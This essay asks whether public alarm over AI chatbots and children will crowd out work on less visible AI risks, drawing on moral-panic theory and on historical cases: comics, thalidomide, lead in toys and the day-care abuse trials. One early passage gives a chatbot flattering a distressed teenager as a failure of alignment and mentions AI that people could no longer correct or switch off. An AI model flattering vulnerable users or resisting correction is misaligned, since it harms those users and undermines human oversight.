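# Whether Moral Panics over AI and Children Will Distort Safety Priorities

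## What a moral panic is and how to tell whether one distorts priorities

A moral panic is a surge of public alarm, out of proportion to the evidence, about a threat to a society's values or young people. The term comes from British sociology of the late 1960s. Politicians and journalists now apply it freely to street robbery, ecstasy, violent videos and many other things, including, more recently, AI chatbots. *On AI and Children*, a 2026 essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that the first tragedies the public connected with chatbots were teenage suicides. Safety researchers had been studying biological attacks and cyberattacks. State legislators in the United States introduced dozens of bills on AI and child safety in 2025. By August 2026 they had introduced nearly 100 on chatbot safety, according to Alex Ambrose's 2026 report for the Information Technology and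 Innovation Foundation, a think tank, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*.

Legislatures, regulators and the safety teams inside companies have limited time. Alarm over children might take up hours and votes that would otherwise go to dangers without identifiable victims, or it might finally get lawmakers to take AI risk seriously. The alarm may also be justified, in which case "panic" is the wrong word for it.

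The other dangers involve frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on huge amounts of data and reward the behavior they like, which leaves them unsure what goals a model has learned. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A chatbot that has learned to flatter a distressed teenager shows a modest failure of alignment. The same kind of failure in a system that people could no longer correct or switch off would mean loss of human control. A model could also help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. These dangers are less visible risks, meaning that they have no identifiable victims yet or that their effects are far off. The term implies nothing about how large or likely they are.

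People who worry about the less visible risks disagree about whether the alarm over children helps their cause. Transformer's late 2025 article *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* presents the optimists' case. Danny Weiss of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media told the publication that concern for children had brought safety into a debate otherwise about beating China. Weiss wants companies to test AI products before children use them, as makers of car seats must. A habit of testing could also catch a model that helps with weapons. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, welcomed the attention but feared a patchwork of laws, each aimed at a different risk.

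In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) rejects the advice to campaign on "current issues". Alfour's organization, ControlAI, talks to British politicians directly about extinction and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It reports briefing more than 150 lawmakers in little more than a year and winning the support of 112. A serious argument for this approach is that if preventing loss of control requires drastic measures, such as an international halt to frontier development, politicians will adopt them only if they understand the danger itself. Allies recruited on other grounds may also leave once their own problem is solved. Still, the support of 112 lawmakers is far from a law, and it doesn't show how a campaign built on child safety would have done with the same people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues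 the opposite, that a technical community raised the alarm about extinction before it had built a coalition broad enough to turn public anger into political action.

### Cohen's account and the five criteria

Stanley Cohen (1972), in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, studied the reaction to the Mods and Rockers, two British youth groups whose disturbances at seaside towns received heavy newspaper coverage in the 1960s. One editor called the incidents "without parallel in English history", but a few years later hardly anyone thought about them.

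In Cohen's account, a moral panic begins when a condition, an episode or a group of people comes to look like a threat to society's values. The mass media present it in a stereotyped form. Editors, bishops and politicians take up moral positions, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and cures. The authorities devise some way of coping or, more often, fall back on an old one. Then the condition disappears, or it gets worse and becomes more visible. Some panics leave only folklore behind, while others change the law. The people at the center of the alarm become "folk devils", visible reminders of what not to be.

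In an introduction written thirty years later, Cohen asked why some events set off a panic and similar ones do not, and compared two British killings of 1993. Two ten-year-old boys murdered James Bulger, aged two. Killings of children by children were extremely rare and not increasing, yet within days the case stood for everything wrong with the country. Newspapers blamed a horror video, but the police later established that neither family had rented it. Two months after Bulger's death, a group of white youths stabbed Stephen Lawrence, a black 18-year-old, and the police failed to bring the suspects to trial. That case led to a major public inquiry but never quite to a panic. Cohen argued that a panic needs a soft target as its enemy, a victim who could be anybody's child, and general agreement that the evil runs through the whole society. The police were too powerful to serve as folk devils,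 and much of the public did not identify with a young black man from the inner city.

This comparison is more relevant to AI than the original study is. Any parent can identify with a victim like a teenager who dies after months of talking to a chatbot. Loss of control over AI has no such victim, so on Cohen's account it is unlikely to cause a panic, however serious the risk. AI companies, however, don't fit the role of folk devils well, because they have the money to defend themselves publicly.

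The sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into a checklist in 1994. David Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, summarizes their five criteria:

- Concern: some conduct or event makes people anxious.
- Hostility: they cast those responsible as folk devils.
- Consensus: the negative reaction is broad and unified.
- Disproportionality: people exaggerate the extent of the conduct or the threat it poses.
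- Volatility: the alarm arrives suddenly and can vanish as fast.

Garland thinks the list leaves out the moral soul-searching that goes with these episodes and the conviction that the problem is a symptom ("it's not just this"), both of which mattered to Cohen. Chas Critcher's *Moral Panic Analysis* (2008) treats the checklist and Cohen's sequence as separate models, the first American and the second British, and gives the 1980s campaign over missing children as the standard American case.

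### Out of proportion to what?

Anyone can check for concern, hostility, consensus and volatility using newspaper archives and opinion polls. Disproportionality is harder to judge because it requires comparing the reaction with the size of the harm, which often nobody knows when an alarm breaks out. Some critics go further and argue that sociologists only ever measure a reaction against their own beliefs about the facts.

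The label has also done damage. In the late 1970s Stuart Hall and colleagues applied it to British alarm about mugging, and the criminologist P. J. Waddington objected both to their reading of the robbery figures and to their view of how people should respond to violence. Others on the left kept using the term to dismiss fear of crime while recorded crime rose. Garland recounts that Jock Young, possibly the first person to put "moral panic" into print, later led a group of criminologists whose slogan was to take crime seriously. Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade showing that various menaces were overblown, set out to show that child pornography on the internet was too. He found a great deal of it, much of it worse than he expected, and wrote a book in 2001 to raise the alarm instead.

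Cohen replied to the critics in the later introduction that calling something a moral panic means people have exaggerated its extent or importance, compared either with what more reliable sources report or with more serious problems. It does not mean that the thing does not exist. The comparison with other problems is the one that matters for a dispute about priorities. Cohen also held that numbers can sometimes settle whether people are exaggerating. For example, if about 200 people a year make fake asylum claims, a newspaper that describes a country flooded with them is exaggerating.

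But Cohen also made concessions. Nobody can convert the symbolic weight of a child's murder into a statistic, and he admitted a tension between applying a universal standard and accepting that people construct that standard. He agreed that sociologists had mostly targeted panics that conservatives started. He said he would like to encourage something like a moral panic about massacres and torture, where the usual failure is indifference. Under-reaction is a mistake too, and anyone who looks for exaggeration should look equally hard for under-reaction.

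An exaggerated alarm can still be about a real problem. Garland adds that an early panic over child abuse may have forced the problem onto the political agenda, after which the facts were bad enough to explain the laws that followed.

People are already applying the label to AI. Ambrose tells policymakers to avoid "moral panic about chatbots and AI" and places chatbots in a long line of technologies that set off a drive to protect children, a pattern that the psychologist Amy Orben has described as a cycle of technology panics. The same report asks for targeted safeguards against documented harms, so it accepts that some of the harm is real. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called warnings of AI catastrophe a moral panic in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. Cohen's asylum test cannot settle whether he is right, because it relies on counting cases and no such catastrophe has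 happened. People who call these warnings a panic and people who issue them are both relying on judgments about how future AI systems will behave.

### American comic books, 1948 to 1954

The controversy over comic books is over, so it can serve as a test of the criteria. In 1953 publishers sold 6.5 comic books for every person in the United States, and more than 90 percent of children read them, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*, an account of research by the library scholar Carol Tilley. After World War II, publishers had added stories for young men returning from military service. Comics had no rating system and children traded them constantly, so crime, sex and gore reached readers of any age.

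Teachers, librarians and juvenile court judges had complained about comics since the early 1940s. In 1948 the complaints grew into a campaign. *Collier's*, a national magazine, published accusations against comics by Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist who treated troubled children. In several towns, schoolchildren burned comics in public. Wertham's 1954 book *Seduction of the Innocent* used case studies to argue that comics led children into delinquency. The *New York Times* praised it, and the National Education Association chose it as book of the year. That year the Senate Subcommittee on Juvenile Delinquency held televised hearings on comics.

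Congress passed no law against comics. The publishers acted first, forming a trade association and a Comics Code Authority with strict rules on drugs, the punishment of criminals and respect for authority. The Comic Book Legal Defense Fund, which advocates for comics and so is not a neutral source, judges in *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics* (2013) that the Code all but destroyed horror, crime and adventure comics.

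There was clearly concern, since women's groups, the national PTA and even pharmacists were lobbying. Hostility focused on the publishers. William Gaines, who published horror titles, came closest to a folk devil when he told the senators that a cover showing a severed head was in good taste for a horror comic. Consensus was broad but incomplete. The Army and General Electric were using comics for their own purposes, Louisiana issued its annual report as a comic for a couple of years, and about 200 children wrote to the subcommittee to defend comics, some of them pointing out that Poe and Shakespeare had murders too.

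Disproportionality took more than half a century to document. The Library of Congress opened Wertham's papers widely to researchers in 2010, and Tilley began comparing the case notes with the book. She published the results in 2012. Wertham "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence", in the words of her article as quoted in SF Encyclopedia's *Wertham, Fredric*. The University of Illinois News Bureau gives examples:

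- Wertham took the words of one 15-year-old, Carlisle, and distributed them among what look like five different boys. He left out Carlisle's remark that he had also learned about robbery from films.
- He put the truancy of a 13-year-old, Dorothy, down to crime comics and her admiration for the heroine Sheena. Her notes mentioned a reading disability, gang membership and running away from home. Wertham had never met her; she was a colleague's patient.
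- He presented another 13-year-old as a devotee of Batman. In the notes the boy preferred Superman and war comics.

Tilley's discovery removes the best-known evidence that comics did harm, though it does not prove that they were harmless. That evidence also had a weakness that anyone could have spotted in 1954 without access to the papers. If nine children in ten read comics, nearly all delinquents will be comic readers whether or not comics have any effect, so even accurate case histories of delinquents who read comics cannot show that comics were the cause.

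Volatility fits only in part. The complaints built up over more than a decade, which is slow for a panic, but they faded once the Code was in place. The Code itself lasted until 2011, when the last major publishers dropped it.

### How an issue reaches the agenda

Political scientists are familiar with public alarms that fade while the rules they produced survive. *Up and Down with Ecology*, Anthony Downs's 1972 essay on the environment, describes an "issue-attention cycle". At first, a problem exists but only specialists care. Then some event brings public alarm, along with optimism that society can fix the problem. In the third stage, people learn what a fix would cost and who would have to give something up. In the fourth, interest declines and another issue takes its place. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programs created during the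 enthusiastic phase keep working. On this account, what legislators create before public interest declines matters a great deal.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why governments take up some measures and not others. Kingdon described three streams that run mostly independently. In the first, people come to see certain conditions as problems. In the second, specialists work on proposals, often for years and before anyone has asked for them. The third is politics, which includes elections, the national mood, and changes of personnel. A policy window is a short period in which the streams meet and a measure that had been stuck can pass. Whoever has a proposal ready when the window opens has a large advantage over those who start drafting then. Kingdon also noticed spillovers, in which success on one subject makes success on a neighboring subject more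 likely.

Downs's cycle suggests that issues displace each other from the public agenda, while Kingdon's spillovers suggest that one issue can help another get onto it. Both happen, so settling the dispute about AI and children requires looking at cases.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on an effective altruism forum, argues that a visible harm leads to general rules when campaigners persuade institutions that it is a symptom of a larger failure. The post offers Britain's Online Safety Act as the model. Concern for children drove the law, and the regulator can now extend its codes without new legislation. Garland identified the same step from a single harm to a larger failure, "it's not just this", as a mark of moral panic. Both panics and sound reforms can therefore involve the claim that a chatbot death reveals something about AI systems in general, and only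 the evidence for that claim can distinguish them.

Anton Leicht, in *AI & Child Safety*, fears that the policy window will close with little accomplished. A narrow measure, such as an age check or a suicide protocol, covers one group of users or one harm. A general measure, such as testing before release, outside audits or incident reporting, can cover many harms, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Leicht expects AI developers to favor narrow measures because these end the pressure for regulation and let a company blame the child or the parents when a safeguard fails. He admits that he doesn't know exactly which general policy should replace them, which is a real handicap in Kingdon's terms. Hyperdimensional's essay is much friendlier to narrow rules and recommends age detection, content limits for minors and parental controls as a sensible law in their own right. Measures like these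 are not a failure if the harm they address is also narrow.

### What would count as distortion

An alarm distorts priorities when it meets two conditions. First, it leads a legislature, regulator or company to give one risk attention, money or staff time that it would otherwise have given to another (crowding out). Second, the evidence available at the time gave more reason to work on the other risk. Crowding out is reasonable when the second condition isn't met, because officials should put a greater problem ahead of a lesser one.

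The main difficulty is working out what would otherwise have happened, which means looking at what was already under way before the alarm. If a bill on weapons risks had sponsors and a hearing date, and its sponsors dropped it to work on chatbots for teenagers, that would be evidence of distortion. If no such bill existed, the alarm did not displace one. If the bill passed with votes that the alarm brought in, the alarm helped. It also counts as a loss if a general measure that could have passed lost to a narrow one in the same period. Timing alone is weak evidence, because bills fail for many reasons. Amended texts, budgets and accounts from people who were involved are better evidence.

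On this definition, panic and distortion can come apart. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, set off an alarm that the evidence fully supported, and even a justified alarm could in principle crowd out something more important. An alarm built on bad evidence could leave a useful general law behind it. Four questions keep these things separate:

1. **How good was the evidence, at the time and later?** Both dates matter. An official who relies on findings that look sound and later collapse has made a different mistake from one who ignores a flaw in plain view.
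2. **Who carried the alarm?** Grieving parents, prosecutors, newspapers, trial lawyers and rival companies want different remedies. Hyperdimensional's essay observes that some of those campaigning on AI and children see the issue as an entry point for a wider fight against the technology.
3. **Was the result a narrow measure or a general one?** The Comics Code was long and strict, but it covered a single medium. Films and television went on as before.
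4. **What happened to the less visible risks?** In cases from before AI, this means the less conspicuous dangers in the same field. For comics, those would be the things in Dorothy's file that Wertham left out: the reading disability, the gang, the running away. Tilley's research shows that he kept them from his readers. Whether schools and courts neglected them because of comics is a separate matter, and it would take budgets and caseloads from the 1950s to find out.

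## Thalidomide in 1962 and lead in toys in 2008

In two American cases, the harm to children was real and doctors could measure it. Thalidomide led to a 1962 drug law that was much broader than the scandal behind it. Lead in imported toys prompted a 2008 law with so many deadlines that the agency responsible had to put off work on fires and carbon monoxide.

### How thalidomide stayed off the American market

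The German company Chemie Grünenthal patented thalidomide in 1954 and sold it over the counter as a sedative, supposedly with no side effects. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), Grünenthal licensed the drug for the American market to Richardson-Merrell, which applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in September 1960.

The application was one of the first that Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, reviewed. According to *50 Years Ago* (Clarke, 2012), Canada and 20 countries in Europe and Africa had already approved the drug. A 1938 law let the FDA refuse a new drug if the company hadn't shown that it was safe, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey thought the company's data were too poor to show that thalidomide was safe, although she didn't know that it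 harmed unborn babies. She asked for more data, and each new submission restarted the 60 days.

About a year later, two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney, separately traced a birth defect to thalidomide. Babies were being born with hands and feet that grew directly from their shoulders and hips, a defect so rare that a few cases in one city were enough to make people look for a common cause. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application. The drug caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. WETA counts more than 2,500 affected babies in Germany and 17 in the United States.

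The United States had a narrower escape than those 17 cases suggest. Companies could give doctors unapproved drugs to test on patients with almost no supervision, and about 20,000 Americans had taken thalidomide this way by 1962.

### From drug prices to proof that a drug works

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began investigating drug companies before anyone suspected thalidomide was harmful. He chaired the Senate's antitrust and monopoly subcommittee, as EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment* notes, and his main concern was price. His hearings also covered misleading advertising and the thin evidence that many medicines worked. His bill would have required companies to prove that a drug was effective. It would also have made them license their patents to competitors after three years, which would have lowered prices.

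By the early summer of 1962, other senators had weakened the bill in committee and removed its patent provision. Then newspapers reported the story of Kelsey and thalidomide, and within three months Congress had unanimously passed a strengthened bill, which President Kennedy signed on 10 October 1962. According to an FDA account of Kelsey's career, the near disaster helped to pass "a pending bill". That is more accurate than Clarke's suggestion that perhaps nobody would have proposed the law without her.

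The new law's central requirement was "substantial evidence" that a drug worked for its stated use. Thalidomide was an odd reason to require this, because it did work as a sedative and the FDA had kept it off the market using safety powers it had held since 1938. If lawmakers had written a bill from scratch in response to thalidomide, they might have required only tests on pregnant animals and stricter control of trials.

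Lawmakers could build on Kefauver's drug bill, which already had years of hearings behind it. The effectiveness requirement was also easy to defend as a safety rule. Every drug carries some risk, so a patient who takes a useless one bears that risk for no benefit. Trials that test whether a drug works also give investigators more time to notice side effects.

Kefauver could not use the scandal to argue for the patent provision, because lower prices would not have prevented the injuries to babies. The companies still had every reason to fight him on prices, so the provision stayed out of the bill.

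Some of the law did address what had gone wrong. The FDA gained control over trials, and patients in them had to give consent. Companies also had to report problems after a drug went on sale, a change that Global Health Now lists alongside the effectiveness rule. The law was a general measure that covered future drugs as well as those already on sale. The FDA had cleared several thousand products since 1938 on safety alone, and it spent the next two decades reviewing them with outside experts and removing those without good evidence of effectiveness. RAPS (2012), a professional society for people who work in regulation, quotes a former FDA commissioner who ranked the date the law was signed with the signing dates of the 1906 and 1938 laws as the most significant in the agency's history.

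### The drugs that never arrived

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the law had done more harm than good. He counted an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs containing a compound not previously on the market) going on sale in the United States each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a friendly profile in a libertarian magazine, he also concluded that the share of ineffective drugs had not fallen, that the cost of developing a drug had doubled, and that weaker competition was adding $50 million a year to what people paid. The campaign for the law had begun with complaints about high drug prices. Peltzman put the net loss at $300 million to $400 million a year, in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

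People who worked on drug policy gave the study an "exceedingly chilly reception," according to an essay on the Cato Institute's website. Economists argued about it in the *Journal of Political Economy*, where *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (McGuire, Nelson and Spavins, 1975) commented on Peltzman's work.

The cause of the decline is the hardest thing to establish. Thalidomide would have made doctors and companies more cautious under any law, and researchers may have been running out of easy discoveries. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, though less steeply, which suggests that the American law explains part of the American decline. Counting new drugs also gives a breakthrough the same weight as a near copy. Peltzman's finding on ineffective drugs is hard to reconcile with the review of older products, in which experts found no good evidence that many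 medicines doctors had prescribed for years worked.

Still, Peltzman had identified a real bias. Newspapers can identify the victims of a harmful drug that the FDA approved, but people who die because it delayed a useful drug usually don't know the drug existed. In 1962 Congress heard a great deal about the first kind of mistake and almost nothing about the second. So even here, with excellent evidence of harm, the alarm may have led officials to neglect a less visible danger. The evidence is much stronger on the number of new drugs than on the number of lives lost.

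### The toy recalls of 2007

Lead damages children's brains at doses too low to make them look ill. The United States banned lead paint in homes and on toys in the 1970s. But in 2007, companies had to recall a series of popular toys, many made in China, because of lead paint and other hazards. The Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008* describes how public alarm over the recalls drew attention to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency with about 400 staff to oversee thousands of kinds of products. Thomas Moore, then one of its two commissioners, wrote in a CPSC letter of March 2009 that the agency had been heading for a decline that would end its usefulness.

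Judging by the commission's figures, the attention came and went quickly. Its safety messages on children's and miscellaneous hazards reached television and online audiences 978 million times in 2007 and 334 million times in 2008.

Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act by overwhelming majorities, and President Bush signed it on 14 August 2008. Even the toy industry's trade association applauded, as Public Citizen's *Changing Positions* later reminded it. The main provisions were:

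- The limit for lead in paint fell from 600 parts per million to 90 within a year.
- A new limit applied to lead anywhere else in a product for children aged 12 or under. It started at 600 parts per million in February 2009 and was to fall to 300 that August and to 100 in 2011, if that was technically feasible.
- The law banned six phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, from toys and child care articles, three of them permanently and three until a panel of scientists had studied them.
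- Independent laboratories had to test children's products, much as some later proposals would have outside auditors check chatbots.
- The commission had to write standards for cribs, walkers and similar goods, two products every six months.
- The public would get a searchable database of dangerous products, and companies would face higher penalties.

The law required about 42 rules or related actions altogether, according to CPSC's *2010 Performance Budget Request* (2009). In 2009 and 2010 alone, the commission had to issue more than twice as many rules as it had issued since 1990.

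### What the commission put off

CPSC's *2009 Performance Budget* (2009) is unusually direct about how the new law crowded out other safety work. Staff marked many projects already planned for the year "Defer/Delay", and the plan says this was because they needed the time for the law. The delayed projects included rules on mattresses that catch fire from cigarettes, flammable bedclothes and faulty cigarette lighters. Work on lithium-ion batteries, stove fires and how people use smoke alarms also had to wait. The commission had helped develop or revise 13 voluntary fire standards in 2008 but planned to work on only three in 2009. For carbon monoxide, the number fell from three to none.

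Some of the work that staff postponed because of the alarm over lead in toys was also about protecting children. They put off designing a laboratory to study how children play with toys, finishing a handbook on pool safety and updating the rule on electric toys.

Staffing figures in the commission's budgets show a similar shift. The figures are for fiscal years, which begin the previous October, so 2009 was the first full year under the law.

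| Full-time positions | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 (planned) | 2011 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 126 | 120 | 104 | 110 | 118 |
| Carbon monoxide | 16 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Children's and other hazards | 169 | 188 | 235 | 321 | 345 |
| Whole agency | 393 | 396 | 435 | 530 | 576 |

Fire safety lost 16 positions in 2009 while the agency as a whole gained 39, but CPSC's *2011 Performance Budget Request* (2010) would have brought the fire program almost back to its 2008 level. The commission had also planned to cut fire safety spending from $20.8 million to $16.8 million in 2009 but spent $20.1 million. The sharp drop in carbon monoxide staff came before the law, so the law can't have caused it.

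Much of the trouble came from late funding. Nord (2009), in *Testimony of the Honorable Nancy A. Nord*, told a House committee that she and Moore had asked for an emergency $29 million immediately after the law passed. Congress approved $25.4 million in March 2009, seven months into the work. Until then, the same number of people had to meet the first deadlines with more than twice the workload, counting two other new safety laws. They missed no rulemaking deadlines in the first six months, but had to defer other projects to do so.

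Nancy Nord was the commission's acting chairman and a critic of parts of the law, so her testimony needs checking. She told the committee that the commission had delayed its rule on portable generators, which kill people by filling houses with carbon monoxide. The operating plan from the same month, also issued under Nord's leadership, shows that research for the rule was continuing despite any delay. In its summary *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act*, Public Citizen, a consumer group that supported the law, blamed Nord herself for undermining it.

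Some of the law's supporters described the problem too. Moore, who called the law a "huge vote of confidence" in the agency, agreed with the staff that some provisions needed more time. He attributed part of the delay to the commission having only two members, who read the law differently, and no third to break the tie. John Dingell, a congressman whose leadership Moore credited with getting the law passed, complained of "unrealistic deadlines". The 2009 staffing figures in the table come from a budget submitted by Nord's successor, Inez Tenenbaum. *Statement of Chairman Inez M. Tenenbaum and Commissioner Robert Adler* (Tenenbaum and Adler, 2012) reports that the commission also stopped its regular review of old safety rules in 2008, citing a lack of resources, and was only restarting it in 2012.

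So there was crowding out, at least for a year or two. Whether it was distortion depends on how the harms compare. House fires killed an average of 2,740 people a year from 2003 to 2005, including more than 400 children under 15 in 2005. Carbon monoxide from consumer products killed about 171 people a year. Nobody had a similar count for lead in toys, but deaths would be the wrong measure, because lead mostly harms children by slightly lowering the intelligence of many of them. The recalls briefly drew attention to this less visible harm.

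The law also seems to have achieved its aim. Senators heard at a 2010 Appropriations Committee hearing that toy recalls had fallen by 75 percent between 2008 and 2009, and recalls for lead by 80 percent. Less checking could also have reduced recalls, but this is unlikely because the commission was adding inspectors at the ports in those years.

The case that the law distorted priorities is much stronger for products at the edges of its scope. Some metal parts in children's bicycles and off-road vehicles contain lead because it makes the metal stronger. Nord testified that no one had seriously suggested that riding them would poison a child. The lead limits applied anyway, and the commission could not grant an exemption, so it had to announce that it would not enforce the limits for the time being. Staff spent time on this while the rules on lighters and bedclothes remained pending.

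### A ready bill and a free hand

When a scandal creates pressure for a new law, legislators tend to pass whatever bill is ready. In 1962, the people who wrote that bill had spent years thinking about the whole drug industry, so a scandal over one sedative led to a rule for every new drug. The 2008 law also included some general measures that had been proposed before the recalls. Moore wrote that the commission had been asking for a better data system for a decade, and Nord said she had originally proposed some of the new enforcement powers. But the lead limits and their timetable were a direct response to the recalls.

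The two laws also gave their regulators different amounts of freedom. The FDA had to demand evidence that drugs worked, but it could decide drug by drug what evidence was good enough. Congress told the safety commission how much lead to allow, in which products and by what date. The commission's career staff objected that the law abandoned the agency's practice of ranking dangers by "an overall assessment of all the risks at stake". They asked for permission to set exemptions and deadlines based on risk.

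Congress had a reason for refusing that freedom, since a regulator can use it to do very little. Before 2008, the commission usually had to complete a long cost-benefit analysis before it could issue a safety rule, and Tenenbaum and Adler complained that this had produced only nine mandatory rules in 31 years. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the commission in 2009 and recommended implementing key parts of the new law faster. The Regulatory Review's *The Challenge of Keeping Hazardous Consumer Products Off the Market* (2014) reports that companies, consumer groups and officials generally agreed that the law's faster procedure for certain products could improve the commission's response, although some officials warned against neglecting costs.

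Congress amended the law in 2011 and gave the commission more discretion, but by then staff had written most of the urgent rules. A 2008 bill that set the goals, let the commission decide the order of work, and provided money from the first day could have dealt with lead paint on toys without delaying the rules on lighters and mattresses, but nobody had such a bill ready.

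## The day-care abuse prosecutions of the 1980s

Doctors could measure the harm from thalidomide and lead, but when American prosecutors charged preschool teachers with mass sexual abuse in the 1980s, their evidence was mostly what children of three or four had told adults, often in answer to leading questions. Investigators never found the satanic cults that some of the children described, though some of those children had probably suffered abuse of a more ordinary kind.

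### The McMartin preschool

In August 1983 a mother in Manhattan Beach, California, told police that Ray Buckey, a teacher at the McMartin preschool, had molested her two-year-old son. According to the television network A&E, the mother said doctors believed that someone had sodomized the boy, but an encyclopedia article, *McMartin Preschool Trials*, reports that medical examinations showed no signs of abuse and that the boy could not identify Buckey in photographs. Police spoke to a dozen other parents, none of whom suspected anything. They arrested Buckey on 7 September, but prosecutors didn't think there was enough evidence to charge him.

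The next day, according to the chronology on the legal history website Famous Trials, the police chief wrote to 200 parents, naming Buckey and asking them to question their children about oral sex, fondling and other acts. *Teachers are indicted at the McMartin Preschool* recounts that nearly every child at the school then went to Children's Institute International, a Los Angeles clinic, for interviews. The number of alleged victims soon passed 300, and some children described satanic rituals and tunnels under the school.

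A grand jury indicted seven teachers in 1984. Two years later the district attorney dropped the charges against five of them, and Buckey and his mother, Peggy McMartin Buckey, went to trial. In January 1990 a jury acquitted her on every count and him on most, but could not agree on the rest. A second jury also deadlocked, and prosecutors did not try him again. Buckey had spent five years in jail. The case had taken longer than any previous American criminal case, and *Abuse of Innocence* (Eberle and Eberle, 1993) reports that the trials cost taxpayers more than $16 million.

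### How the interviews produced accusations

The McMartin children had at first denied any abuse, the Eberles report. Interviewers at the clinic thought that frightened children needed help to talk. Danny Davis, Buckey's lawyer, told the documentary makers Retro Report that he never saw a tape in which a child accused anyone spontaneously. Davis had a client to defend, but psychologists who read the transcripts had similar worries. The techniques that critics object to fall into four groups, according to Wood (2000), in *How Sexual Abuse Interviews Go Astray*. All of them appeared in the McMartin interviews:

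- Suggestion: the interviewer brings up something the child hasn't mentioned.
- Influence: the interviewer puts pressure on the child, for instance by reporting what other children have already said.
- Reinforcement: the interviewer praises a child who describes abuse and shows disappointment with one who doesn't.
- Removal from direct experience: the interviewer asks the child to pretend or guess, often through a puppet, instead of remembering.

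Interviewers also repeated questions that children had already answered, which tells a child that the first answer was wrong.

In 1998 Sena Garven, James Wood and two other psychologists tested the McMartin interview techniques in *More Than Suggestion*. A stranger visited preschool classes, read the children a story and handed out treats. A week later, interviewers asked 66 children aged three to six about petty misdeeds he had not committed. Children who heard only suggestive questions agreed with 17 percent of the false accusations. When interviewers added praise, disapproval and reports of what other children had said, children agreed with 58 percent, in interviews of about five minutes.

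Two years later the researchers tested some of these techniques separately on 120 children aged five to seven. In *The Effects of Reinforcement on Children's Mundane and Fantastic Claims* (Garven and Wood, 2000), children whom interviewers had rewarded for accusations made false ones 35 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the other children. For bizarre events, such as a helicopter ride away from school, the rates were 52 percent and 5 percent. Many children repeated their claims in a second interview, after the rewards had stopped. These findings help explain why preschoolers in the day-care cases came to describe tunnels and rituals.

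Agreeing that a visitor misbehaved is very different from describing a rape, and no ethical experiment could test whether the same questioning produces false accounts of rape. But the real interviews lasted much longer than five minutes, and parents and therapists kept asking for months. The experiments show that these methods can create false accusations, but not that every McMartin accusation was false. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that one mother had gone to the police before the publicity and the parents' meetings began. The judge told jurors that the alleged "programming process" therefore could not account for all the children.

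Nobody had done these studies when prosecutors brought the early cases. The psychologist Maggie Bruck makes this point in a statement published in the National Center for Reason and Justice's *The Case of Marilynn (Lynn) Malcom*, and recalls the slogan of the time, "Believe the Children". But lawyers had long distrusted leading questions. By October 1984, newspapers had also reported that a similar case in Jordan, Minnesota, was in trouble, so officials who brought new cases after that had some warning.

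### The spread to other towns and to Britain

Kenneth Lanning, an FBI agent who specialized in the sexual abuse of children, first heard an allegation of ritual abuse in early 1983 and eventually consulted on several hundred such cases. Police officers, therapists and social workers learned about ritual abuse at conferences. Lanning's *Investigator's Guide to Allegations of "Ritual" Child Abuse* (1992) describes one conference where more than 100 people copied down a list of 29 "symptoms" of satanic abuse in preschoolers. The list included a preoccupation with urine and feces, which is common in four-year-olds.

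Some defendants fared much worse than Buckey. A New Jersey court sentenced Kelly Michaels, a preschool teacher, to 47 years in prison. She served five before an appeals court overturned the conviction. Bernard Baran, a day-care worker in Massachusetts, was 19 when police arrested him and 41 when he left prison. In Edenton, North Carolina, about 90 children made accusations after therapy that in some cases lasted ten months. The first arrests there came in 1989, five years after the cases in Jordan, Minnesota.

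In Britain the suspects were more often poor families than day-care staff. In a charity's 1990 survey, 14 of 66 child protection teams said they had received reports of ritual abuse. Social workers in several places took children from their homes. In 1991 the government commissioned a study from Jean La Fontaine, an anthropologist at the London School of Economics.

### What the reviews found

Lanning tended to believe the stories at first, but their growing number changed his mind. Believers spoke of 50,000 human sacrifices a year, more than twice the number of known murders in the United States. Police dug where witnesses told them to and found no bodies. Lanning argued that a few people might keep a murder secret, but thousands of conspirators would quarrel, make mistakes and inform on each other.

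The largest review was *Characteristics and Sources of Allegations of Ritualistic Child Abuse*, a federally funded set of studies by Goodman, Qin and colleagues, who surveyed psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers, and then prosecutors, police and social service agencies. The respondents reported 12,264 accusations, according to Deseret News' *Study finds little proof of satanic abuse* (1994), but none came with clear evidence of an organized satanic cult.

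Only 36 percent of the clinicians and 22 percent of the agencies replied, and people with a case to report may have been more likely to answer. Most clinicians had no such case, while a very small group, each claiming scores of patients, accounted for most of the accusations. When Goodman and colleagues asked for evidence, respondents cited things such as scars, drawings or a patient's statement under hypnosis. Most respondents believed the claims anyway. In cases that involved recovered memories, their belief in the ritual details rose with the number of bizarre features but not with the evidence for them.

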